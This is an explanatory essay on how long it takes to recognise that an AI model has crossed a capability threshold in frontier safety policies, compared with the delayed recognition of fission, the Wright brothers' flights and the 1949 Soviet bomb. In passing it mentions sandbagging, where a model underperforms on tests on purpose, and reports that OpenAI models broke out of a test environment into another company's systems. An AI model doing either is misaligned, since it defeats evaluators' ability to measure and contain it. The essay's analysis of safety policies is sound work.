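# Recognizing an AI capability threshold only after it has been crossed

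## Capability thresholds and the delay in recognizing them

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models had carried. Its safety policy required those protections once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, said Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 could do this, and allowed for lifting the protections if later tests put the model below that threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in a post about its revised policy that levels fixed in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. By August 2026, according to a news item on the site of the brokerage Webull, the company was acting as though its models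 had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. This working assumption does not identify which model first had the ability.

Many AI developers now have rules that require certain protections if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the company documents that contain these rules as a foundation for recent laws in California, New York and the European Union. Such a rule protects people only if someone notices the model's dangerous ability in time to act.

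A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a policy requires new protections or restrictions. The policy is usually a *frontier safety policy*, a published document in which a developer ties safeguards to such thresholds ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). A *crossing* is the moment when a system first has the ability that a threshold describes, whether or not anyone knows it. The *detection lag* is the gap between a crossing and its recognition, which can be measured in time or by how much more capable the newest models have become in the meantime.

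The delay in recognizing a threshold is sometimes better measured by how far models have advanced than by how much time has passed. Anthropic supported a large trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, to study the risk from its models. The results remained ambiguous, especially because, as Anthropic explained, such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Even a clear result for the tested model would have come after at least one stronger model was available.

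Developers rely on *capability evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do, to find a crossing. Some are question sets that a computer marks quickly. Others need human participants. In an uplift study, for example, novices attempt a task with and without the model, and researchers compare how often they succeed. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, treats the quick tests as weaker evidence than the slow ones with human participants. Both kinds depend on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, added training or more computing time. A model may do badly because it lacks the ability, because the testers asked in the wrong way, because it refused the question, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

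### Five dates

Behind any late recognition lies a sequence of dates:

1. The ability exists. This is the crossing.
2. A first sign of it goes on record, perhaps as a test score, a log entry or a conversation that a user saves.
3. Somebody suspects a crossing.
4. An authority, such as the developer or a government, declares one.
5. The safeguards that the threshold calls for are working.

Months can pass before anyone reads a test record properly. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest of several incidents during the company's model testing occurred in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents concerned model behavior and did not involve a capability threshold, but recognition of a threshold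 can be delayed in the same way.

People can also suspect a crossing that the developer has not declared. The top danger level in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, is called Critical. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted outside experts who thought the models had reached Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not say whether they had and pointed to a review in progress. One of the experts, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought this could be disputed, because the definition requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this case may not have covered the full range. OpenAI declared its first Critical crossing in *Path to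 Astra* (2026), for a different model. It had written 25 days earlier, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule one out.

Safeguards can also take full effect later than their announced date. Anthropic's May 2025 protections included filters that block answers about weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the filters' coverage that lasted until April 2026.

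Safeguards can also come before a developer declares that a threshold has been crossed, as they did with Claude Opus 4. A *precautionary determination* is a decision to apply a threshold's safeguards because the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. The developer does not have to wait for proof, but will sometimes guard against an ability that the model lacks.

The crossing is usually the one date that nobody can look up, because an ability can exist for a long time before anyone tries to use it. Write $t_c$ for the crossing, $t_s$ for the first recorded sign and $t_d$ for the declaration. The true lag then has two parts:

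$$t_d - t_c = (t_d - t_s) + (t_s - t_c)$$

Documents can show how much time passed between the first sign of a crossing and its declaration. The time between the crossing and that first sign is unknown, but a genuine sign cannot come before the crossing, because a model cannot display an ability it does not have. The measured lag is therefore normally a lower bound. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, gets a high score when it first runs the relevant test in March, and declares a crossing in June. The recorded lag is three months, but the true lag is at least five.

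The lower bound fails when the first sign was spurious, such as a high score on questions whose answers the model had memorized, because the lag is then measured from too early a date. An upper bound is harder to establish. If an earlier model failed the same test, the crossing presumably came later, but only if the testers had drawn out everything that model could do. Anyone reporting a lag also has to say what counts as recognition. An engineer may suspect a crossing months before the company declares it, so two people can agree on the facts of a case and still report different lags.

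### Thresholds written in advance and transitions named afterwards

Sometimes a threshold has already been written down, but people are slow to recognize that a system has met it. In other cases, people define the decisive step only in retrospect. Physicists in the 1930s, for example, had no document stating which result would count as the beginning of the nuclear age, and historians who pick one do so knowing about the bomb.

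If a threshold was written down beforehand, one can at least ask whether the evidence on a given day met it. For a transition that people named only afterwards, part of the delay is the time they needed to form the idea, and the length of the delay depends on which event the historian chooses as the start. A delay of several years in the history of physics therefore can't be used directly as an estimate for a company that has already written down its danger levels.

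The Turing test is an intermediate case. In its popular form, a machine passes if it converses so well that people take it for a human. The milestone had a name for decades, but the test had no agreed version, and no institution could have settled whether a machine had passed. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the milestone as "whooshing by" while daily life carried on.

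Writing a threshold down helps only partly, because the wording may be vague. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes industry thresholds for leaving unclear whether they refer to a model's raw ability or its ability in particular circumstances. A model might successfully attack a well-defended computer system with an expert's guidance well before it can do so with a novice's. If the threshold doesn't specify the user, it has two possible crossing dates, and a developer that tests only with novices will find the later one.

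In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. One of the policy's two criteria for automated AI research is an observed or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress. A developer that waits to observe the doubling can declare the threshold met only after some of the faster progress has already happened.

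### From threat scenario to safeguard

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

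Setting a capability threshold begins with a threat scenario, an account of how a catastrophe could happen. For biological weapons, a small group with undergraduate science training might use a model's advice to produce and release a known pathogen. Experts then identify what a model would need to be able to do to make the scenario realistic, and that ability becomes the threshold. Since nobody can safely carry out the scenario to check for this ability, the developer needs a substitute test. Finally, the policy requires safeguards to be in place before the developer releases a model that reaches the threshold or, at the highest levels of some policies, before the developer continues development.

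The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment for the testing step, which a developer can use in order, starting with the cheapest. The developer can first compare the new model with an older one it has judged safe, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks. If the new model scores lower on all of them, further testing may be unnecessary. Otherwise the developer can test for bottlenecks, the skills that experts believe attackers need but lack, such as hands-on laboratory technique. If the model seems able to supply those skills, researchers can simulate a large part of the scenario with human novices, some of whom have access to the model. In practice developers may run these assessments side by side, but the slower ones matter most for models near a threshold, so results take longest for the models that need them most urgently.

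Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. The results did not show that the risk was high, either. Tests on which models score this well are *saturated*, meaning they no longer separate one model from another.

Most safeguards at the end of the chain are either filters and access controls, which keep users from misusing a model, or security measures, which protect its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who has them can run it without the filters. Nine of the policies in METR's comparison also set conditions for halting plans to release a model, and eight set conditions for halting development. Testing typically takes place during training, before release and after release. Each time, someone has to decide what a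 score implies about a threshold worded in terms of people and weapons, and this step can delay a declaration even when every test has run on schedule.

### Why capability, and how compute differs

Capability thresholds stand in for limits on harm, which is what a policy aims to reduce. The most direct rule would cap the probability and size of the harm, as aviation regulators do for the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that this is hard to copy because frontier AI has little history and may fail in unprecedented ways, while aviation has extensive data on failures that engineers understand. Testers can more easily establish that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen than estimate how likely an epidemic is to follow. However, a capability threshold can miss the circumstances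 of use, such as who has access and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

Laws have often used a cruder measure, training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

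A compute threshold has almost no detection lag. A cluster of chips that sustains 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second reaches a total of 10<sup>25</sup> after about eleven and a half days and 10<sup>26</sup> after about 116 days, so the developer can calculate both dates before training starts. But the total gives only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do. More compute has so far brought more ability, while better algorithms have reduced the compute that a given ability requires. A compute threshold can therefore exclude a small model with a dangerous ability and include large harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that compute is at best a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

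Capability thresholds track danger more closely than compute thresholds do, but nobody can schedule when a model will cross one or measure the crossing directly. A developer may use both kinds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU AI Act, depends on the compute thresholds in law, but its Preparedness Framework does not.

### Where the delay comes from

An ability that is absent from one model may be strong in the next, with no intermediate result to give warning. If elicitation is weak, a test shows less than the model can do. Some abilities are discovered only after release, when large numbers of people try things that no tester had thought of. Even when the evidence is available, decisions take time because people have to interpret unclear results, argue over wording and accept the consequences of declaring a crossing. The choice of comparison can slow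 them further. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, most policies judge a new model by what it adds to the AI systems already available, and a series of small additions can take developers past a dangerous level without any one release standing out. Some policies use a fixed baseline to guard against this. METR records that OpenAI measures a model's help to novices with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021.

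## Nuclear fission, powered flight and the first Soviet bomb

For a few older technologies, historians can date the decisive step closely enough to measure how long it went unrecognized. Physicists first split uranium atoms in the spring of 1934 and realized it at the end of 1938. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a powered airplane in December 1903, but much of the world did not believe it until August 1908. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and President Truman told the American public 25 days later. American officials had decided two years before the Soviet test what they were looking for and had built a system to detect it, whereas nobody had written down a threshold for fission or a procedure for confirming flight.

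### Uranium, 1934 to 1939

An element's atomic number is the number of protons in its nucleus. Uranium, with 92, was the heaviest element known in 1934, when Enrico Fermi and his group in Rome began bombarding one element after another with neutrons. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. In many elements, the nucleus absorbed the neutron, then emitted an electron as one of its neutrons became a proton. This raised the atomic number by one. Fermi expected uranium to produce element 93, which nobody had found.

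Some of the uranium did that, but other uranium nuclei absorbed a neutron and broke into two large pieces, which is fission. *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, by Emilio Segrè, a former member of the group, dates the group's first report on uranium to May 10, 1934. A half-life is the time in which half of a radioactive substance decays, and a single new element should have had only one. *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (Holden, 1989) lists four for the radioactivity: 10 seconds, 40 seconds, 13 minutes and 90 minutes.

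To find out which element was responsible, the group dissolved the uranium and tested whether the radioactivity would separate with known elements. It did not separate with any element between lead and uranium, so they concluded that it came from an element heavier than uranium. The tests were sound for the elements they covered, but nobody in Rome checked the much lighter elements, because nobody thought a neutron could turn uranium into one.

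The physics of the day seemed to rule out fission. No experiment had shown a neutron knocking anything heavier than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus. A successful theory supported this rule, as Pearson (2015) explains in *On the belated discovery of fission*. A charged fragment has to get through an electrical barrier to escape, and in George Gamow's theory of 1928 its chance of doing so falls exponentially as the product of its charge and the remaining nucleus's charge rises. An alpha particle leaving uranium takes 2 protons and leaves 90, a product of 180. Two equal halves would have 46 protons each, a product of 2,116. By this reckoning, Pearson says, a slow neutron is 10<sup>−453</sup> times as likely to split uranium in half as to eject an alpha particle.

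The calculation assumes that the neutron strikes one piece of the nucleus and dislodges it without affecting the rest. In 1936 Niels Bohr proposed that the neutron instead shares its energy with the whole nucleus. Gamow had already compared nuclei to drops of liquid, and a drop that vibrates hard enough can split in two. Bohr and a colleague considered how a nucleus might vibrate, but they pictured it as an elastic solid. Nobody combined these ideas until the last days of 1938.

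Chemists had made a separate mistake. Uranium and its neighbors belong to a separate series, the actinides, and element 93 has a chemistry more like that of the rare earths. But the periodic table of the 1930s placed uranium below tungsten, so chemists expected element 93 to fall below rhenium and behave like it. One of the common products of fission is technetium, element 43, which sits directly above rhenium and closely resembles it. The Rome group therefore found a substance with the chemistry they had predicted for element 93. They could not have recognized it as technetium, which Segrè himself helped to discover three years later. Decades afterwards, an Italian chemist repeated their procedure and separated out technetium.

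Pearson treats the physicists' belief as the main obstacle. Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, a reply to Pearson, objects that this is only half of the explanation. For four years, leading radiochemists such as Otto Hahn in Berlin were certain they were seeing elements beyond uranium, so physicists saw no pressing reason to question their own ideas about the nucleus. Segrè and Holden both describe the chemical error at length, which supports Sime. Each mistake also helped hide the other, because the chemists used the physicists' rule to choose which elements to test for, and the chemists' results gave the physicists nothing to explain.

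### The pulses behind the foil

Fission could also be detected without chemistry. The two fragments fly apart with about 200 million electron volts of energy and strip a great many electrons from any gas they pass through. An ionization chamber registers these electrons as an unmistakably large electrical pulse.

Fermi's group had a uranium sample, a neutron source and an ionization chamber arranged in a way that could have detected fission, but they were looking for new, short-lived substances that gave off alpha particles. Ordinary uranium constantly gives off alpha particles, so they covered the sample with thin aluminum foil to stop those. Alpha particles from a short-lived substance would have a longer range and would get through. The foil also stopped the fission fragments, which carry so much charge that they lose their energy quickly. The group saw nothing and did not publish. The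 record survives in the notebooks of one member, Edoardo Amaldi.

Others came just as close to discovering fission. At the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, James Chadwick and Maurice Goldhaber also used a foil. Segrè had only "been told" that a group in Zurich saw the large pulses and blamed a fault in the detector. Holden describes in more detail how Gottfried von Droste searched for alpha particles with an oscilloscope in Berlin. According to Holden, the beam sometimes shot off the screen and took a while to come back. Von Droste attributed this to electrostatic effects and stopped it with aluminum foil. Holden thinks he could have seen the pulses from fission if he had turned down the magnification instead.

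These stories rest partly on recollections from half a century later, and a large pulse alone would not have revealed its cause. Segrè admitted he could not say whether his group would have understood it. Still, a recent discovery had shown physicists why they should investigate unexpected counter readings. In Berkeley, Ernest Lawrence's counters kept registering particles after he switched off his cyclotron, a particle accelerator, so he arranged for the counters to switch off with it. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot noticed similar behavior early in 1934 and asked a colleague to check the counter. It was working properly. Joliot and his wife, Irène Curie, had discovered artificial radioactivity.

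### Noddack's suggestion and the four years after it

In September 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that Fermi had not ruled out all the lighter elements, and suggested that a heavy nucleus might break into several large pieces. According to Segrè, the groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew her article. Neither they nor Noddack tested the idea.

The usual explanation is that the suggestion contradicted accepted physics and came with no experiment. Segrè later gave a more personal reason, which Pearson repeats. Noddack and her husband had discovered rhenium, but their 1925 claim to have also found element 43 had hurt her standing because nobody could confirm it. Holden rejects this because Segrè did not discover the real element 43 until 1937, too late to affect her standing in 1934. That argument is not conclusive, since nine years without confirmation might have made colleagues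 wary. Her choice of journal also mattered, because few physicists read it. Leo Szilard, who was searching for a nuclear chain reaction at the time, never saw the article.

Fermi's group stopped working on uranium in 1935, and the work passed to Irène Curie in Paris and to Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin. As the chemistry improved, the results became harder to explain. By 1937 the Berlin group had to assume that several of its supposed elements existed in multiple long-lived energy states, which was almost unheard of. In 1936 Strassmann had believed that he had found barium, element 56, in irradiated uranium. According to Pearson, Meitner told him to leave the matter to the physicists and throw the result away. In July 1938 Curie and Pavel Savitch reported a substance with a half-life of 3.5 hours whose properties were "those of La", or lanthanum, element 57. The substance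 did contain lanthanum, but they did not say that uranium had produced it, and Hahn was convinced that Curie's chemistry was wrong.

Hahn and Strassmann then found what they took for radium. Meitner, whose family was of Jewish origin, had fled Germany in July, but she kept in touch by letter. She and other physicists doubted the radium result, and Sime credits her with urgently asking for a more thorough test. Radium and barium are chemically similar, but when barium bromide crystallizes in stages, any radium in the solution collects in the first crystals. When Hahn and Strassmann added genuine radium as a check, it behaved as expected, but their new substance stayed evenly spread through the barium because it was barium itself. In the paper they submitted on December 22, 1938, they accepted this as chemists but wrote that, as nuclear chemists, they could not yet bring themselves to take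 such a drastic step.

Meitner spent Christmas in Sweden with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, and they worked out how a nucleus that behaved like a liquid drop could divide. Frisch returned to Copenhagen on January 1, 1939, put uranium in front of an ionization chamber, and detected the large pulses that a dividing nucleus would produce. He submitted his result and the joint paper on January 16.

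Pearson says that Meitner could not at first explain the barium Hahn and Strassmann had found, and mentions that her name is missing from their paper. Sime disputes the implication that she was left off for that reason. Meitner assured Hahn at once that a uranium nucleus could break apart, and he then added the suggestion to the proofs. He and Strassmann left her off because they could not safely name a Jewish exile as coauthor in Nazi Germany. Hahn later claimed the discovery for chemistry alone.

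Recognizing fission took four years and seven months, from the Rome report to the barium paper. Twelve days before Hahn and Strassmann submitted that paper, Fermi had received the Nobel Prize, partly for supposedly new elements that were in fact fragments of uranium. Segrè thought anyone who had really understood Noddack's point could have discovered fission in 1935, although hindsight makes such a clue look more obvious than it was. Frisch's experiment, at least, would have been no harder to perform in 1935.

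### The Wright brothers, 1903 to 1908

The Wright brothers always knew what they had done. Their best flight on December 17, 1903, at Kill Devil Hills near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. In 1904 they moved their experiments to Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture eight miles from their home in Dayton, Ohio, with a public road and a trolley line beside it. On October 5, 1905, they flew 24 miles in 38 minutes, mostly by circling the field.

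Before their first trial at the pasture, the Wright brothers invited the newspapers of Dayton and Cincinnati. According to Fred Kelly's *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, about a dozen reporters came, but the engine misfired, there was hardly any wind, and the machine hopped some sixty feet. One or two returned the next day, when the machine did no better, and after that none came back. Passengers on the trolley later saw the brothers in the air and went to the *Dayton Daily News* to ask why it had printed nothing. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor told Kelly. An editor at another Dayton paper often rode the trolley with the Wrights and felt sorry for them. Orville confirmed to him that they regularly stayed up for five minutes or more, but spoke of it so casually that the editor decided there was no story.

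Amos Root, who published a magazine about beekeeping, drove across Ohio and saw the first complete circle in September 1904. According to the Library of Congress' *Huffman Prairie*, his articles in the magazine were the only accurate coverage of the flights there in 1904 and 1905. He had to wait to publish, and Root (1905) told his readers that he had spent the summer under "a promise of secrecy". Kelly writes that Root also offered an eyewitness account to *Scientific American*, which did not follow it up.

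People now remember Scientific American's doubts about the Wrights' flights because of *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances*, which the magazine published in January 1906. Some online copies are dated January 1905, but that must be wrong because the article discusses flights from the autumn of 1905. The article argued mainly that American reporters were too enterprising to have missed such flights near a fairly large town. But the Dayton editors had printed nothing because they did not believe the flights had happened, so Scientific American was treating the result of their disbelief as independent evidence.

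*Scientific American* called the Wrights' 1903 flight successful in June 1904, which contradicts the popular story that experts dismissed the brothers as unknown mechanics until 1908. Its editors' doubts in 1906 were about the enormous improvement since that flight, from less than a minute in the air to more than half an hour. The blog post *Wrong about the Wright brothers* (2020) points out that anyone who seriously followed the subject knew of the brothers, and that Samuel Langley, the best-funded American experimenter, had contacted them. In December 1905, Britain's Aeronautical Society heard a letter from Orville about the long flights. Its president remembered hearing of earlier successes, called the new result extraordinary and asked for details.

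Anyone who checked the Wrights' claims could confirm them quickly. In December 1905 a member of the French Aero Club cabled his nephew in Ohio and asked him to investigate. The nephew forwarded the message to his father, Henry Weaver, who had never heard of the Wrights. Weaver went to Dayton, met Orville, talked to a banker's family and to farmers near the field, and reported to Paris on December 6 that he was convinced. In the spring *Scientific American* sent questions to seventeen witnesses whom the Wrights had named and got eleven replies. On April 7, twelve weeks after the skeptical article, *Scientific American*'s *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) credited the brothers with having solved "the problem of the century". The magazine's readers thus got confirmation about six months after the 24-mile flight.

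Some people who respected the Wrights still doubted their claims. Most members of the French Aero Club remained skeptical after hearing Weaver's letter, and a leading German aeronautical journal called the flights a bluff. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly* traces the French skepticism to a failed attempt to copy the Wrights' gliders. French experimenters had seen photographs and descriptions of the gliders in 1903, but they misunderstood how the brothers controlled them, got poor results, and concluded that the Wrights had achieved little.

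The brothers' own secrecy seems to have caused some of the delay after 1904. Kelly, their authorized biographer, argues that journalists invented this secrecy to excuse their own failure. His argument is largely persuasive for 1904, when the brothers had invited the press and were flying beside a trolley line, but it does not fit what they did next. In a letter read to the Aeronautical Society and reprinted in *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright*, Orville explained that the flights had begun to attract attention, and that they had stopped suddenly "to prevent the construction of the machine from becoming public". The brothers then did not fly for two and a half years. The historian Tom Crouch, in Smithsonian magazine's *1908*, says that for commercial reasons they did not want to show the machine without a patent and a signed contract.

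The Wright brothers wrote to the US War Department in 1905, and an officer replied that the department would take no action until a machine was shown "by actual operation" to be able to fly level and carry an operator. The Wrights' machine had already done both many times. The department did not send anyone to look, and the brothers would not fly again without a contract.

The deadlock ended in 1908, when the US Army and a French syndicate had both agreed to buy. That May, reporters hid in the woods near Kitty Hawk for days and watched the brothers practice. Wilbur gave the first public demonstration on August 8, almost four years and eight months after the first flight. At a racecourse near Le Mans in France, he banked, flew two circuits and landed in front of an audience that had expected a bluff. Earlier, less certain news had already influenced people building flying machines. *Navigating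 the Air*, a specialist's account from about 1907, reports that the Wrights' fame had spurred inventors to build more than twenty machines in 1906 alone.

### The Soviet test of August 1949

Soviet leaders kept their bomb project far more secret than the Wrights kept their airplane. But they could not keep the debris of an explosion out of the atmosphere, and American officials had planned to detect it. In March 1947 the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, set up a committee on the problem, which reported in June in *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947). In September General Eisenhower made the air force responsible for a detection system. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation FITZWILLIAM* describes how its staff used American nuclear tests at Eniwetok, in the Pacific, to try out all the available equipment and methods for detecting distant explosions.

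An interim detection network was in routine operation by the spring of 1949, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records. Weather planes carried paper filters that trapped radioactive dust. On September 3, five days after the Soviet test in Kazakhstan, one plane flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians measured 85 counts per minute on a filter. That was 35 above the alert level, according to Northrup and Rock's account in the CIA's internal journal. It was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes.

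The staff investigated this one as well. More planes went up, and Washington alerted the British, whose crews made special flights instead of waiting for their next routine one on September 14. The navy analyzed rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated September 9, still listed volcanic activity and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford as possible explanations, alongside an atomic explosion in Asia. Chemists at a contractor and at the Los Alamos laboratory then identified fresh fission products, and meteorologists traced the air back to its origin. By September 19 the air force's detection office had concluded that the source was a plutonium bomb. The enclosures to the U.S. Air Force's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1949) show that a panel of senior scientists agreed the next day. Truman made his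 announcement on September 23.

Both parts of the detection lag are known in this case. The first sign was recorded five days after the explosion, and the declaration came twenty days later. The Soviet government had not disclosed the crossing date, but analysts worked it out from the evidence. They first placed the explosion between August 27 and 30. They then went back to old acoustic recordings, found weak signals they had missed, and apparently fixed the time to within ten minutes.

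The forecasts were much worse. In July 1948 the CIA's director told Truman that a Soviet test by mid-1950 was remotely possible, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. An interagency committee repeated this a year later. Analysts had some good evidence by then. A State Department cover note to the 1949 estimate mentions a completed plant, apparently for extracting plutonium, but cautions that the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract. On September 20, more than two weeks after the alert, a CIA office that had little contact with the scientific side issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. The director later told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months", which is defensible if the error is measured from mid-1950, but it was nearly four years if measured from mid-1953.

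The system detected the explosion promptly but gave no warning of it, because it could not detect a reactor or a stock of plutonium. The planes had been flying routinely for only a few months, so if the Soviet project had been a year faster, its first test would have come before the network was ready. The forecasts gave no reason to hurry, and the network was ready in time only because its planners had not waited for agreement about when they would need it.

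### Which delays were avoidable

The delay caused by the instruments was the easiest to avoid. Fermi's group needed the foil to block uranium's own alpha particles, which would have swamped the ones they wanted to detect. But a single run without the foil, or with the amplification turned down, would have shown them what else it was blocking, and they did not need to suspect fission to try that. Others could have run a similar check on the pulses they reportedly blamed on their equipment. The American detection staff checked their 112th alert even though the previous 111 had come to nothing, which gave them far better grounds for dismissing it than the physicists had.

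A wrong theory is harder to guard against, because the people who hold it cannot tell that it is wrong. Fermi could not reasonably have been expected to believe in fission in 1934, but he could have followed Noddack's advice and tested for the lighter elements before claiming a new one. That required only that he not choose his tests based on the theory alone. The chemistry was confusing enough that some delay in recognizing fission was probably inevitable, but it did not have to last four and a half years.

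The Wrights' secrecy should be judged separately from the weak reporting on them. They chose to stop flying, and no outsider could have forced them to give a demonstration, but the disbelief was avoidable. Weaver made a short trip to find out whether they had flown, and *Scientific American* settled the question by post. Any Dayton newspaper could have settled it in 1905 by paying a reporter's trolley fare.

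The last cause is that nobody had the job of looking. The War Department was the obvious choice to watch for the airplane, but it waited for the inventors to bring proof. For the Soviet bomb, by contrast, the American government assigned and funded the monitoring and accepted more than a hundred false alarms. Assigning someone to watch works only for something people can already describe. Nobody could have set up an office in 1934 to watch for fission, because nobody had a clear idea of it apart from Noddack's one suggestion.

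AI developers with written capability thresholds can describe what they are looking for, and they employ people to look for it. In that respect they are closer to the air force in 1949 than to Fermi. But a bomb scatters debris even if nobody is ready for it, while a model's ability may leave no trace until somebody elicits it. An evaluation is therefore more like the experiment in Rome, where the researchers decided in advance, for sensible reasons, what their apparatus would let through.

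## How abrupt technological change is, and what hindsight does to the record

The histories of fission, flight and the Soviet bomb show that people can miss a decisive step for years or recognize one within weeks. They don't show how often either happens, because historians write about such cases for being memorable. They have little to write about when a technology improves slightly every year in public view. To find out whether the memorable cases are typical, one has to count the gradual ones too.

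### Jumps measured in years

The research group AI Impacts attempted a count of this kind for sudden jumps in performance, hoping to learn how likely one is in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) follows 38 trends across 21 case studies, on subjects from bridges to chess programs.

The group expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which it came early. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have needed 100 years. Only five have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend:

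$$\frac{800 - 600}{2} - 5 = 95$$

AI Impacts counted every jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and found at least one in 20 of the 38 trends. It called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to fall clearly outside it. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Record it broke | Years ahead of trend |
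|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
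| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. The Great Eastern was 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But AI Impacts lacked data on ships in general and used warships as a stand-in, and warships had been growing along an even steeper curve. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The choice of record also matters. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020),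 Katja Grace of AI Impacts calls much of the data at least somewhat unreliable and expects that closer study could change one or two of the ten.

The way the trends were selected is a bigger problem for estimating a general rate of jumps. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share that did, a little over half, is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. Even in this sample, large robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of new data points and accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. Some famous inventions produced no jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling before penicillin could have been in wide use, and they fell fastest slightly too early for penicillin to be the cause.

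Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that Grace remarks on a single point four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that did much to start the present era of AI, was a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend covered only two years. Ten years is a sensible cutoff for bridges and pyramids, but AI developers replace their models within months. A jump worth four years of progress would not count in this study, even though it could take a model past several capability thresholds at once.

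The study also dates the moment when a record moved, which may be far from the moment when anyone noticed something important. New York held a parade for the 1858 cable, and an atomic explosion was obvious to anyone near it. Physicists overlooked fission for years, but the explosives record doesn't show that delay because it moved only in 1945. The series of airspeed records begins with the Wrights' first flight in 1903, so there is no earlier trend to compare that flight with. The only jump of more than ten years in that series was made by a British jet in 1956. A large jump in something people already measure is usually easy to see. The long delays in the historical cases occurred because nobody was measuring the ability or few people believed in it.

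Some of the jumps followed gradual progress that the record did not show. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they reached that range, a single flight to Ireland added sixteen years of speed gains to the record at once. The missile of 1957 is a clearer example. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches, and one that can cross the ocean must travel at around 7,000 knots. Grace concludes that someone who followed the separate trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump.

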